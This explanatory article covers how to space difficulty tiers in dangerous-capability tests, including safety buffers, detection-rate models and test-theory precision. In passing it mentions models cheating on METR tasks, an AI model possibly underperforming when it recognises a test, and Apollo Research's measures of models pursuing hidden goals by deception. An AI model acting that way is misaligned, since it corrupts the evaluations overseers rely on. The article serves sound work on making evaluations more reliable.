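# How far apart to space difficulty tiers in dangerous-capability tests

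## How a capability ladder can miss a jump between two assessments

A dangerous-capability assessment is a round of tests to find out whether a model could help people cause severe harm, or could cause it without human help. The companies that train the most capable models run these assessments, usually before a release, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's guide to practice among its large member developers, lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out by itself. A developer that finds a dangerous ability should strengthen its safeguards, for instance by guarding the model against theft or restricting who may use it.

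Evaluators can rarely test the harm itself, so they use stand-in tasks. For example, it would be unsafe to have a beginner build a pathogen to see whether a model's advice works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes choosing tasks that correlate closely with the abilities the harm would require, measuring the model on them, and treating failure as evidence that the model cannot cause the harm. As long as that argument holds, the developer can release the model without special precautions. The *danger threshold* is the capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

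Developers mostly write these thresholds in words. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's policy with those of its competitors. OpenAI's policy puts a model at the "High" cyber level if, among other things, it can automate "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Someone has to decide which test tasks represent a reasonably hardened target, so where the threshold falls among the tasks is partly a matter of judgement.

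### Tiers and distances

A *capability ladder* is a set of test tasks for one dangerous capability, ordered from easiest to hardest, and a *tier* is a group of tasks on it that are about equally hard. AISI, for example, grades cyber tasks by the expertise they require. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, describes a scale from technical non-experts through experienced practitioners to nation-state actors.

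Evaluators use tasks of graded difficulty because a single hard task gives them little information until a model passes it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats to the successes: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were at work, and a network misconfiguration gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. The failures are also hard to interpret, because results from that network alone can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol fell just short or never came close. Results on AISI's easier networks can help narrow this down.

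In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend mixing task difficulties in most cases, and sometimes adding tasks below the danger threshold so that evaluators can follow a model's progress towards it. They also criticise pass-or-fail scoring because a model that gets 90% of a procedure right but slips on the last step scores zero.

Distances on a ladder need a unit, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses human working time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A *doubling* is a twofold rise in time horizon, so going from 4 hours to 32 hours is three doublings. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such figures overstate what models manage in real work, because test designers favour tasks that a machine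 can mark as right or wrong. If he is right, a model may be further from real danger than its horizon suggests. That affects where to put the threshold, but not how to count the doublings needed to reach it. For ladders without human times, test theory offers the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A 50% chance of success on a task is 0 logits, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2.

### Why models move between tests

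Google DeepMind's researchers say that evaluations cannot run constantly in practice. According to the Frontier Model Forum, mostly automated comparisons with older models take days, and closer tests of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings call for more work. Outside evaluators often have limited access and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). METR (2026) had ten business days for its capability tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. The tests also take time to make. AISI spent five months making the network that the two OpenAI models broke into, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

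Developers can test a model throughout training, but the results give a poor picture because a half-trained model may do badly on tasks that it will manage after fine-tuning. They therefore test at intervals. The *assessment interval* is the time, or the growth in training, between two full rounds of testing. Developers have stated it both ways. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety policies, records a move from a trigger based on training growth to reports every three to six months. A *jump* is the gain in measured capability between two consecutive assessments, and it can have several causes.

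*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles its training compute and also finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. The model should then improve as much as it would have with four times the compute and the old method. These gains are the easiest to plan for. Google DeepMind's researchers assume that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with compute, research effort and data, but they don't assume this for calendar time.

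Capability gains from reasoning training are less regular. Developers train a *reasoning model* by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to work through long chains of thought before answering. Changes made late in training can add capability with relatively little compute, so a developer who watches only compute may underestimate their effect. The Frontier Model Forum gives extended reasoning as an example of a new ability that may need its own assessment, even in a model that looks weaker on ordinary benchmarks. Google DeepMind's researchers say that some level of reasoning coherence might unlock several abilities together, though they expect such thresholds to have a small effect.

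A model can also become more capable without further training. A *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with a specialised one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. *Elicitation*, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance in a test, is therefore important. Even good elicitation goes out of date quickly. If someone outside the company finds a technique that works through ordinary access, users of a released model gain abilities that nobody has assessed.

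### How wide the buffer must be

To avoid crossing a danger threshold without noticing, developers try to act before they reach it. A *warning level* is a lower point on the ladder, set so that reaching it prompts action, and the *safety buffer* is the distance between the warning level and the danger threshold. People often confuse the question of how far below the threshold to put the warning level with the question of how many tiers to place along the way. The width of the buffer follows from simple arithmetic that doesn't involve the number of tiers.

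Call the warning level W, the danger threshold T, and the largest jump that can happen in one interval J. Assume for now that tests measure capability exactly and that capability never falls. Take the last assessment at which the model is still below W. By the next one it has gained at most J, so it stands below W + J. If the buffer is at least as wide as J, then W + J is no higher than T, and the model must still be below the threshold. It is no longer below W, so it is inside the buffer, and the evaluators have their warning. Repeating the step, the model is still below W + kJ after k assessments. The general condition for at least k assessments inside the buffer is therefore

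T − W ≥ kJ.

A larger k gives the developer more time to respond before the model crosses the threshold. With k = 1, the evaluators are sure to find the model in the buffer once, but it may cross the threshold the next day. With k assessments in the buffer, the first warning comes at least k − 1 full intervals before the crossing, so a developer that needs one whole interval to tighten its security should plan for k = 2.

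Suppose the warning level is 4-hour tasks and the danger threshold is 32-hour tasks, which leaves a buffer of three doublings. These are round numbers for illustration and don't come from a developer's policy. The worst starting point is a time horizon just under 4 hours, because the model is as close to the danger threshold as it can get without triggering the warning. If its time horizon doubles twice before the next assessment, it reaches just under 16 hours, which is still inside the buffer. If it doubles four times, it reaches just under 64 hours, and evaluators learn at the same assessment that it has passed both the warning level and the danger threshold.

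| Jump in each interval | Time horizon at the following assessments, starting just under 4 hours | Assessments inside the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | just under 8, 16, 32, then 64 hours | 3 |
| 1.5 doublings | just under 11.3, 32, then 90.5 hours | 2 |
| 2 doublings | just under 16, then 64 hours | 1 |
| 3 doublings | just under 32, then 256 hours | 1 |
| 4 doublings | just under 64 hours | 0 |

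If the buffer is narrower than J, whether a jump causes a miss depends on where the model starts. With jumps of four doublings, a model at 1 hour moves to 16 hours, which is inside the buffer. Only a model that starts between 2 and 4 hours jumps past it. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in the four doublings below the warning level, from 15 minutes to 4 hours, the chance of a miss is one in four.

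One way for a developer to meet the condition is to lower the warning level. If capability can jump four doublings between assessments, guaranteeing one assessment between the warning level and the threshold requires a warning level of 2 hours, and guaranteeing two requires 7.5 minutes. A warning level of 7.5 minutes would trigger for models far below the threshold. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations limit development needlessly and can erode the trust evaluators will need when a real risk appears.

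The other way is to test more often, which makes J smaller. This works well for gains that build up steadily, but less well for a new scaffold, which can arrive all at once between any two tests, however close together. A developer also can't simply wait for signs of a jump before testing more often, because by the time anyone notices the jump, it may be larger than the safeguards can handle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one policy for this reason.

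All of this depends on J, which is a forecast. Google DeepMind's researchers write that less predictable gains require wider margins, and that past some point adequate margins become impractical. They are reassured by studies in which performance on a task almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling. However, many of those studies held the scaffold fixed, and the researchers acknowledge that better scaffolds might produce larger jumps.

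The pace of progress also matters when assessments are a fixed time apart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that pace, a six-month interval holds 1.5 doublings, and a three-doubling buffer guarantees two assessments. If the pace doubles, the same interval holds three doublings, and the buffer guarantees only one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a METR estimate that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with wide uncertainty (about 1.3 to 3 times). That estimate concerns capabilities in general, so time horizons may not have sped up by the same factor.

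If an assessment can understate a model's capability by as much as e, for example because of weak elicitation, then a model that seems to be just under the warning level may really be e above it, and the buffer has to be at least kJ + e. The allowance for e may need to grow over time, because capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports.

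### What extra tiers change

Suppose the ladder in the example also had tiers at 8 and 16 hours, and a model passed a tier when its time horizon was at least as long as the tier's. The model that jumps from just under 4 hours to just under 64 would then pass four tiers at one assessment instead of two. The evaluators would still have had no chance to test it while its time horizon was 8 or 16 hours, and even a hundred tiers inside the buffer would not change that.

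Extra tiers give evaluators a more precise estimate of a model's capability. On a ladder with only the 4-hour and 32-hour tiers, a model with a time horizon of 5 minutes fails both, and so does a model at 3 hours 50 minutes. Yet a jump of four doublings would take the weaker model to 80 minutes and the stronger one past 61 hours. With added tiers at 15 minutes and 1 hour, evaluators could distinguish the two models and test the stronger one again sooner. The added tiers would improve safety only if evaluators moved up that next test.

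Tiers inside the buffer are similarly useful once a model has landed there. A model at 5 hours can make another jump of two doublings and still be under the threshold, whereas almost any gain will carry a model at 30 hours over it. The two-level ladder gives the same result for both.

A finer ladder also gives a more precise record of past jumps. If a model fails both levels of a two-level ladder and its successor passes both, evaluators know only that the jump exceeded three doublings. It could have been slightly more than three or as many as nine, which leaves them little basis for choosing J for the next buffer.

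## A mathematical model of detection when some danger levels go untested

The buffer arithmetic above assumed that tests measure an AI model's capability exactly, or understate it by no more than a known amount. Real tests can miss an ability altogether. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the effects of such misses mathematically. Its equations give the chance that evaluators never notice an AI model crossing a danger threshold, and the delay before they notice, for any pattern of strong, weak and absent tests along a ladder.

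### From test sensitivity to an estimate of danger

Bova and colleagues place every test on one scale, y, by the severity of the danger it can reveal. In their examples, y runs from 0 to 10. An AI model has a true level on this scale, y_t, which nobody observes. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which a test shows the AI model to be capable, or 0 if no test does. The equations don't allow false positives, so a test above the true level always comes out negative and the estimate is never too high.

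Tests below the true level can come out negative too, for instance because a task is a poor stand-in for the real ability. The *test sensitivity*, r(y), describes how well the tests cover each level. To see how it works, cut the line into thin slices. In a slice of width Δ at level u, the tests detect the ability with probability of about r(u)Δ. They miss it with probability 1 − r(u)Δ, which for a thin slice is almost the same as e^(−r(u)Δ). The estimate is no higher than some level x only if every slice between x and the true level misses. Multiplying the misses together adds up their exponents, which gives

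P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), where the integral runs from x up to y_t.

The integral is the area under the sensitivity curve between x and the true level. Where r is 2, tests across a stretch one level wide have an 86% chance of detecting the ability. The chance falls to 39% where r is 0.5 and to about 10% where r is 0.1.

Bova and colleagues judge a set of tests by three quantities. The bias is the average of the estimate minus the truth. This definition makes it negative, although they describe it as positive, so "shortfall" is a clearer word for its size. The chance of a miss is the probability that evaluators have not detected that the AI model crossed the threshold by the time it reaches the top of the scale. The lag is how far past the threshold the AI model is when evaluators first detect the crossing, averaged over the cases in which they do. If danger rises by one level per time step,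 the lag in levels equals the lag in steps.

### Detection under different patterns of testing

The paper's main examples compare a strong set of tests with a weak one, with the danger threshold at 5. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results that Bova and colleagues state. Where they describe a case without giving numbers, the table adds figures calculated from the same formulas. The figures for the untested gap use an illustrative range of 4 to 6. A threshold at 8 matches the case they describe where the threshold is above most of the testing.

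| Pattern of testing | Chance of a miss, strong tests | Chance of a miss, weak tests | Lag, strong tests | Lag, weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate at every level | 0.005% | 8% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| Rate is 0.1 up to level 6, full above it | 0.03% | 12% | 1.40 | 2.17 |
| No tests between levels 4 and 6 | 0.03% | 14% | 1.50 | 2.37 |
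| Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, threshold at 8 | 82% | 82% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With even coverage, the weak tests catch the crossing in 92% of cases despite having a quarter of the strong tests' sensitivity. This is because each further level that the AI model climbs gives them another chance. Bova and colleagues credit the result to the consistency of the testing. The shortfall settles at about 1/r, which is half a level for the strong tests and two levels for the weak ones.

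When sensitivity collapses above level 6, for example because evaluators had no money to build harder tests, the strong tests still miss only 9% of crossings, while the weak ones miss 41%. The strong tests detect most crossings between levels 5 and 6, the only range beyond the threshold that is still well covered. The weak tests relied on the higher levels to catch crossings they missed in that range.

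The average lag for the weak tests falls here from 1.55 to 1.27, although the testing has become worse. The average covers only the crossings that evaluators detect, and most of the late detections have become misses. With the threshold at 8, the average lag is only about one level, but the chance of a miss is 82%. The lag could not exceed two levels in any case, because the scale ends at 10. A short average lag therefore can't be interpreted without the chance of a miss.

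Testing only beyond the threshold has another problem. The chance of eventual detection stays high, but evaluators know very little until the AI model reaches the tested region. When its true level is 5, their average estimate is about 1.1. With the strong tests, the average estimate rises from 1.5 at true level 6 to 6.0 at true level 7, so a forecast of the AI model's next jump based on these estimates would be far too high. Stopping the tests at level 6 causes the opposite error. When an AI model climbs from level 6 to level 10, the average estimate rises only from 5.5 to 6.4.

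Leaving a gap in testing around the threshold has much the same effect as testing only beyond it, except that estimates stay accurate until the AI model reaches the gap. In the illustration, no test can reveal the crossing while the model's danger level is between 5 and 6, however strong the tests on either side are.

Less sensitive tests require a wider safety buffer. Suppose evaluators set a warning level a distance B below the threshold and test with constant sensitivity r. The chance that the AI model reaches the threshold without any test in the buffer detecting it is e^(−rB). Keeping that chance at 5% requires rB to be about 3, so the buffer must be 1.5 levels wide with strong tests (r = 2) and 6 levels wide with weak ones (r = 0.5). Six levels is more than the whole scale below a threshold at level 5. The buffer must be wider still to allow for jumps in capability between assessments.

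### Where to spend a limited budget

Bova and colleagues identify two failure modes from these cases. First, the bias can change much faster at higher levels of capability, so accurate past estimates don't guarantee an accurate estimate for the next AI model. Second, long lags appear when evaluators concentrate their tests before the threshold and neglect the levels after it. Fixing the lags, for instance by moving tests beyond the threshold, may not improve the estimates below it.

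They then ask how an evaluator who can't afford to cover the whole scale should build up a set of tests over time, when the threshold is still some way above current estimates. If the evaluator could accurately forecast the next AI model's danger, the best plan would be to spend everything on tests at and just below that level. But the forecast is based on earlier estimates, which are biased low. The new tests are therefore placed too low on the scale, and the next estimate is too low again. Their first finding is that spending only near the current frontier makes this bias grow consistently from round to round. An evaluator who extrapolates a steady trend is also slow to recognise when danger begins to rise faster.

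The opposite plan is to spend everything at the threshold, and as far as detection alone goes the formula favours it. Take a fixed amount of sensitivity beyond the threshold, equal to a rate of 0.5 across the five levels from 5 to 10. Packing the same amount into the stretch from 5 to 6.25, at a rate of 2, leaves the chance of a miss at 8% and cuts the lag from 1.55 to 0.39. (This treats sensitivity as equally cheap at every level, which is the simple case that Bova and colleagues assume.)

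Their second finding is that this plan leaves evaluators unable to follow the trend. This matters because the threshold may be too high, particularly if several moderate abilities are more dangerous together than each is alone. Governments and developers also need time to prepare a response, and they may cut spending on tests or allow faster development if they see little sign that the threshold is near. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing each period's budget between tests near the estimated frontier, which keep the estimates current, and tests of higher severity, which limit the lag. They give no ratio for the split, and they support it more with these arguments than with a calculated optimum. They add that an evaluator who starts late has to reach the same sensitivity in less time, with fewer past readings to show where to aim.

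Competition between developers makes the balance harder to keep. In one simulation, funding for new tests starts high and then falls as the commercial rewards grow. The early tests work well for a while and the bias shrinks, which may persuade people that they understand the danger. Then the AI models' capabilities go beyond what the tests cover, and a large bias appears just past the threshold.

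Bova and colleagues also warn about sampling only a few steps in capability. In their equations, an AI model that goes from level 4 to level 8 in one step faces the same tests as one that takes four steps, and the final estimate has the same distribution. But with the single step, evaluators miss the three readings in between, which could have shown them how danger rises with capability. If their estimates are already too low, the bias can then jump without warning, possibly when the AI model is already beyond the threshold. A sudden rise in the estimate is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that danger has sped up or that the earlier tests were too weak. Where past estimates have lagged and the threshold is close, Bova and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps.

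### How well the assumptions hold

The equations assume that danger lies on a single scale, and general benchmark scores give some support for this. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analyses the data behind an index that combines 39 benchmarks. One component accounts for about half of the variance in scores. The median correlation between a single benchmark and the index is 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96, though each benchmark is an input to the index. Benchmarks from the same category correlated less with each other (a median of 0.68) than benchmarks from different categories did (0.79), so limiting a ladder to one subject may not make it one-dimensional.

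Another component of the scores, which was borderline significant, separated Anthropic's Claude models from several OpenAI models. The Claude models did well at tasks requiring a series of actions on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's analysis does not settle whether a single ability drives most scores or developers work on everything at once. In the second case, a developer that concentrates on one dangerous skill could produce an AI model that passes a high tier on a ladder and fails a lower one, which the single line does not allow.

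The assumption of no false positives already looks weak. METR (2026) found that its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat on tasks. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these figures as robust. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, a wider gap than the three-doubling buffer in the earlier example. Bova and colleagues' estimator would be especially vulnerable to this problem because the highest pass sets the estimate and the estimate never falls, so one false pass on a top tier would raise it permanently.

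Their equations also assume that if the tests at some level miss an ability in one AI model, they miss it in its successors too, so only newly reached levels provide new information. Bova and colleagues mention an alternative in which every assessment gives all the tests above the current estimate another chance to detect the ability. Suppose an AI model climbs one level per assessment from 5 to 10. If the weak tests have constant sensitivity, these repeated chances cut the probability of a miss from 8% to less than 0.1%. If sensitivity falls above level 6, they cut it from 41% to 3%. Which version is more accurate depends on why tests miss. Bad luck in a particular run will not recur every time, but a badly designed task or a weak scaffold will probably keep failing until someone replaces it.

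The most serious limitation is that nobody has measured r(y). Bova and colleagues tried to infer it from two real sets of tests. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, reported how often AI models pursued hidden goals by deception in six families of tasks. METR reported pass rates for OpenAI's o1 on 50 families of tasks and partial credit on a harder set. Some of these tests clearly target more severe dangers than others, but Bova and colleagues could not turn the results into detection rates. They note that real evaluations combine several sets of tests, that false positives occur, and that the rate of false negatives may change as AI models improve. It could rise, for example, if an AI model learns to underperform when it recognises a test. They also want separate experiments to calibrate each test. The rates of 2, 0.5 and 0.1 are therefore illustrative, and the percentages in the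 table can be used to compare patterns of testing but not to predict how often a real evaluator would miss a crossing.

### Later work with measured difficulty

In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) used METR's data on how success falls as tasks get longer instead of the unmeasured sensitivities. He simulated an assessment every three months from 2025 to 2030, with time horizons doubling about every seven months. A complete evaluation covered tasks ranging from those the AI model would pass 90% of the time to those it would pass 10% of the time. The threshold was a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 290 hours of human work.

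In the same data, the cost of running a task roughly doubled with each doubling of the time a human needs to do it. In Bova's model, evaluators whose budget is too small drop the hardest tasks first. Because of this cost growth, halving the budget removes only about the top doubling from a ladder that spans many doublings.

He then compared two ways of scoring the remaining tasks. One fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length and reads off the time horizon, as METR does. The other adds up the success rates with more weight on harder tasks, which he considers similar to common practice. The fitted curve detected the crossing on time even under tight budgets. The weighted score detected it late and was more likely to miss it entirely as budgets shrank, because a model can't earn points on tasks that evaluators have dropped, whereas a curve fitted to the easier tasks can be extrapolated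 to harder ones.

This suggests that good scoring can make up for missing upper tiers, but the simulation's assumptions favor the fitted curve. The simulated AI models follow exactly the type of curve that the method assumes, all with the same slope. Bova observed that the slopes in the real data varied considerably and used their average for simplicity. With a different slope, the same results on easy tasks would imply a different time horizon. The simulated models also improve along a smooth trend, so the simulation doesn't test how the method handles a sudden jump in capability.

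Neither version works out how often to test. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) does this for a related problem, the upkeep of AI agents whose reliability drifts. Its best interval between evaluations is √(2c/(κq)), where c is the cost of a batch of tests, q is the speed of the drift and κ is the weight on the resulting losses. The formula holds when sampling error is small compared with the drift over one interval. If the drift is four times as fast, the interval should halve, and if testing costs four times as much, it should double. The derivation assumes gradual drift, so it suits gradual gains from training better than sudden gains from a new scaffold. In this model, testing at any interval is worth nothing if the operator fixes the repair schedule in advance, because the results cannot change it.

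## How spacing and task count determine precision

The S-shaped curve that Bova fitted to success rates comes from *item response theory*, which was developed for examinations. Evaluators can also use it to work out how precisely a set of tasks can locate a model on a ladder, and how much precision they lose when they divide a fixed number of tasks among more tiers.

### From ability and difficulty to a chance of success

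The simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, gives each candidate an ability, B, and each question a difficulty, D, both in logits. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

p = e^(B − D) / (1 + e^(B − D))

*Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* describes the logit as a general unit that users can convert into whatever unit suits their subject. On a ladder built on human working time, the conversion needs one extra number, the *slope* s, which is the fall in a model's log odds of success each time the task length doubles. For a model with a 50% time horizon of h and a task of length t,

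log odds of success = s × log₂(h/t).

With a slope of 2, the model passes 88% of tasks half as long as its horizon and 12% of tasks twice as long. With a slope of 0.4, the figures are 60% and 40%. METR calculates its time horizons from a curve of this form (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

A task gives the most information about a model's ability when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. If ability rises by a small amount δ, the chance p of passing a task rises by p(1 − p)δ. The variance of a single result is also p(1 − p). Squaring the rise per unit of ability and dividing by the variance gives the task's *information* about ability, which is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, so one task at 50% gives as much information as about 25 tasks at 99%. Information from independent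 tasks adds up, and the *standard error* (the typical error in the ability estimate) is one divided by the square root of the total.

If all L questions are evenly matched, the standard error is 2/√L logits. Popular Measurement, a periodical on test theory, gives a range of 2/√L to 3/√L for useful tests and notes that halving the error takes four times as many questions.

### A benchmark as a sensor

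Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, compare a benchmark to a sensor that works within a limited range. When every task is too hard for a model, its score can't separate low ability from very low ability, and the same problem occurs at the high end when every task is too easy. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty is precise over a narrow range. Spreading those questions across more difficulty levels widens the range but makes the results at each level noisier.

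They illustrate this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula behind the index, which is the same logistic curve applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single task. A model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

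Ihle and Bynke invert the curve to estimate a model's index from its score. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, gives an index of 161.6, with an uncertainty of 0.75. A score of 95% gives 176, with an uncertainty of 4. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, the uncertainty is 0.15 doublings at a score of 50% and 0.8 doublings at 95%.

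This probably overstates the loss, because Ihle and Bynke assume that scores scatter by the same amount everywhere on the curve, though they acknowledge that the real scatter is smaller near the ends. If chance on individual tasks were the only source of scatter, going from 50% to 95% would multiply the error by 2.3 instead of 5. The loss is still serious for a ladder whose top tiers a model has nearly finished. METR warns on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

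One remedy is to combine several benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* did when it pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single scale using a modified version of the index method. For a danger threshold, Gekker and colleagues recommend measuring both at the critical level and within a margin of it, which amounts to centring the test's range on the threshold.

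### Forty tasks at one level or on eight tiers

METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 give a realistic slope. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to the statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. The two lengths are 3.42 doublings apart and the log odds of success differ by 1.39, so the slope is about 0.41 logits per doubling.

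Suppose evaluators have 40 independent tasks and know the slope. If they place every task at the model's horizon, the total information is 40 × 0.25 = 10. The standard error is 1/√10 = 0.316 logits, which is 0.78 doublings at this slope.

Suppose an evaluator spreads 40 tasks over eight tiers one doubling apart, with five tasks in each tier and the model's horizon in the middle. The tiers lie 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 doublings from the horizon on each side, where each task contributes information of 0.247, 0.228, 0.195 and 0.157. With ten tasks at each distance, the total information is 8.28 and the standard error is 0.86 doublings. This is about as precise as 33 tasks placed exactly at the horizon.

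With a steeper curve of 2 logits per doubling, the same four distances give information of 0.197, 0.045, 0.007 and 0.001, and the total falls to 2.49. The ladder's standard error is 0.32 doublings, compared with 0.16 for 40 tasks at the horizon. The ladder is only about as precise as 10 tasks at the horizon, because most of its tiers are far too easy or far too hard.

But evaluators don't know a model's horizon before testing, so they can't be sure of placing the tasks there. The table gives standard errors, in doublings, for models whose horizon is higher than the centre of the tasks.

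| Slope (logits per doubling) | Layout | Horizon at the centre | 2 doublings above | 4 doublings above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 40 tasks at the centre | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 0.41 | Eight tiers of five | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 40 tasks at the centre | 0.16 | 0.59 | No usable estimate |
| 2 | Eight tiers of five | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

With the steep curve and a jump of four doublings, the model has a 99% chance of passing all 40 tasks at the centre, which leaves evaluators with only a lower bound. Even after a jump of two doublings it passes all 40 about half the time, so the figure of 0.59 is optimistic. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describes the same problem in examinations, where tests concentrated at one difficulty give precise scores near that point but much less precise scores away from it.

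Test designers have an established way to choose between the layouts. *Measurement Precision, Test Construction and Best Test Design* defines the best evenly spaced test, for a given length and target range, as the one with the smallest worst-case error in that range. By that standard, if a jump could be anywhere from zero to four doublings, the wide eight-tier ladder is slightly better on the shallow curve and much better on the steep one. It loses little precision when success falls off slowly. It loses much more when success falls off fast, but that is also when evaluators most need it.

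If L tasks are evenly spread over W logits, the sum of their information can be replaced by an integral, and the standard error at the centre is √(W / (L × tanh(W/4))), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Older charts for designing examinations agree with this formula. *Richard Woodcock's Test Construction Nomograph* gives about 60 questions for a precision of 0.3 logits over a 4-logit range, where the formula gives 0.296. *Computerizing Woodcock's Test Construction Nomograph* (Pedler, 1993) gives 0.25 logits for 75 questions over 3 logits, as does the formula. For the eight tiers, which cover 3.2 logits on the shallow curve and 16 on the steep one, the formula gives standard errors of 0.86 and 0.32 doublings respectively.

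Real tests are less precise than these figures suggest. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or 1.4 doublings below the estimate and 2.1 above it. That is about as wide as the interval from 40 ideal tasks, though METR used far more. METR explained that it had too few long tasks to set a firm upper bound. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 fell.

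These errors belong in the e term of the earlier buffer condition, T − W ≥ kJ + e. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of not underestimating a model by more than e needs e to be about 1.65 standard errors. On the eight-tier ladder, that is 0.5 doublings with the steep curve and 1.4 with the shallow one, which is nearly half of a three-doubling buffer.

### Why the curve is shallow

The curve is shallow partly because of how METR fits it. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on easy ones flatten the whole curve. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as passed. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Those figures imply a slope of at least 0.6. At a slope of 0.64, the 40 tasks would locate the horizon to 0.49 doublings if they were all at one difficulty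 level and to 0.60 if they were spread over eight tiers.

Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about three times the true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within four times. Under METR's model of these errors, an expert's estimate is within half a doubling of the true length only 26% of the time, compared with 63% for the average of four human timings. So evaluators who sort tasks by expert estimate into tiers one doubling apart will put most of them in the wrong tier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of METR's 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate. The problem is probably worst in the top tiers. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), recalled that only about 5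 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings.

A task's length can be a poor guide to its difficulty, even when the length is measured perfectly. Gekker and colleagues give the example of cryptography puzzles that take a long time because a computer has to try many possible keys, although the solution is easy to find. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Tiers at 4, 8 and 16 minutes would have nearly the same difficulty. Moss saw little curvature in his own fit, but found that tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty.

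These findings suggest that a ladder's slope depends partly on how well its designers sorted the tasks. If they ordered tasks by measured difficulty for AI models instead of by human time, success should fall faster from tier to tier and each task should be more informative. This only works for tasks that some models have already passed. For a top tier that every model fails, evaluators have to rely on human time or expert judgement.

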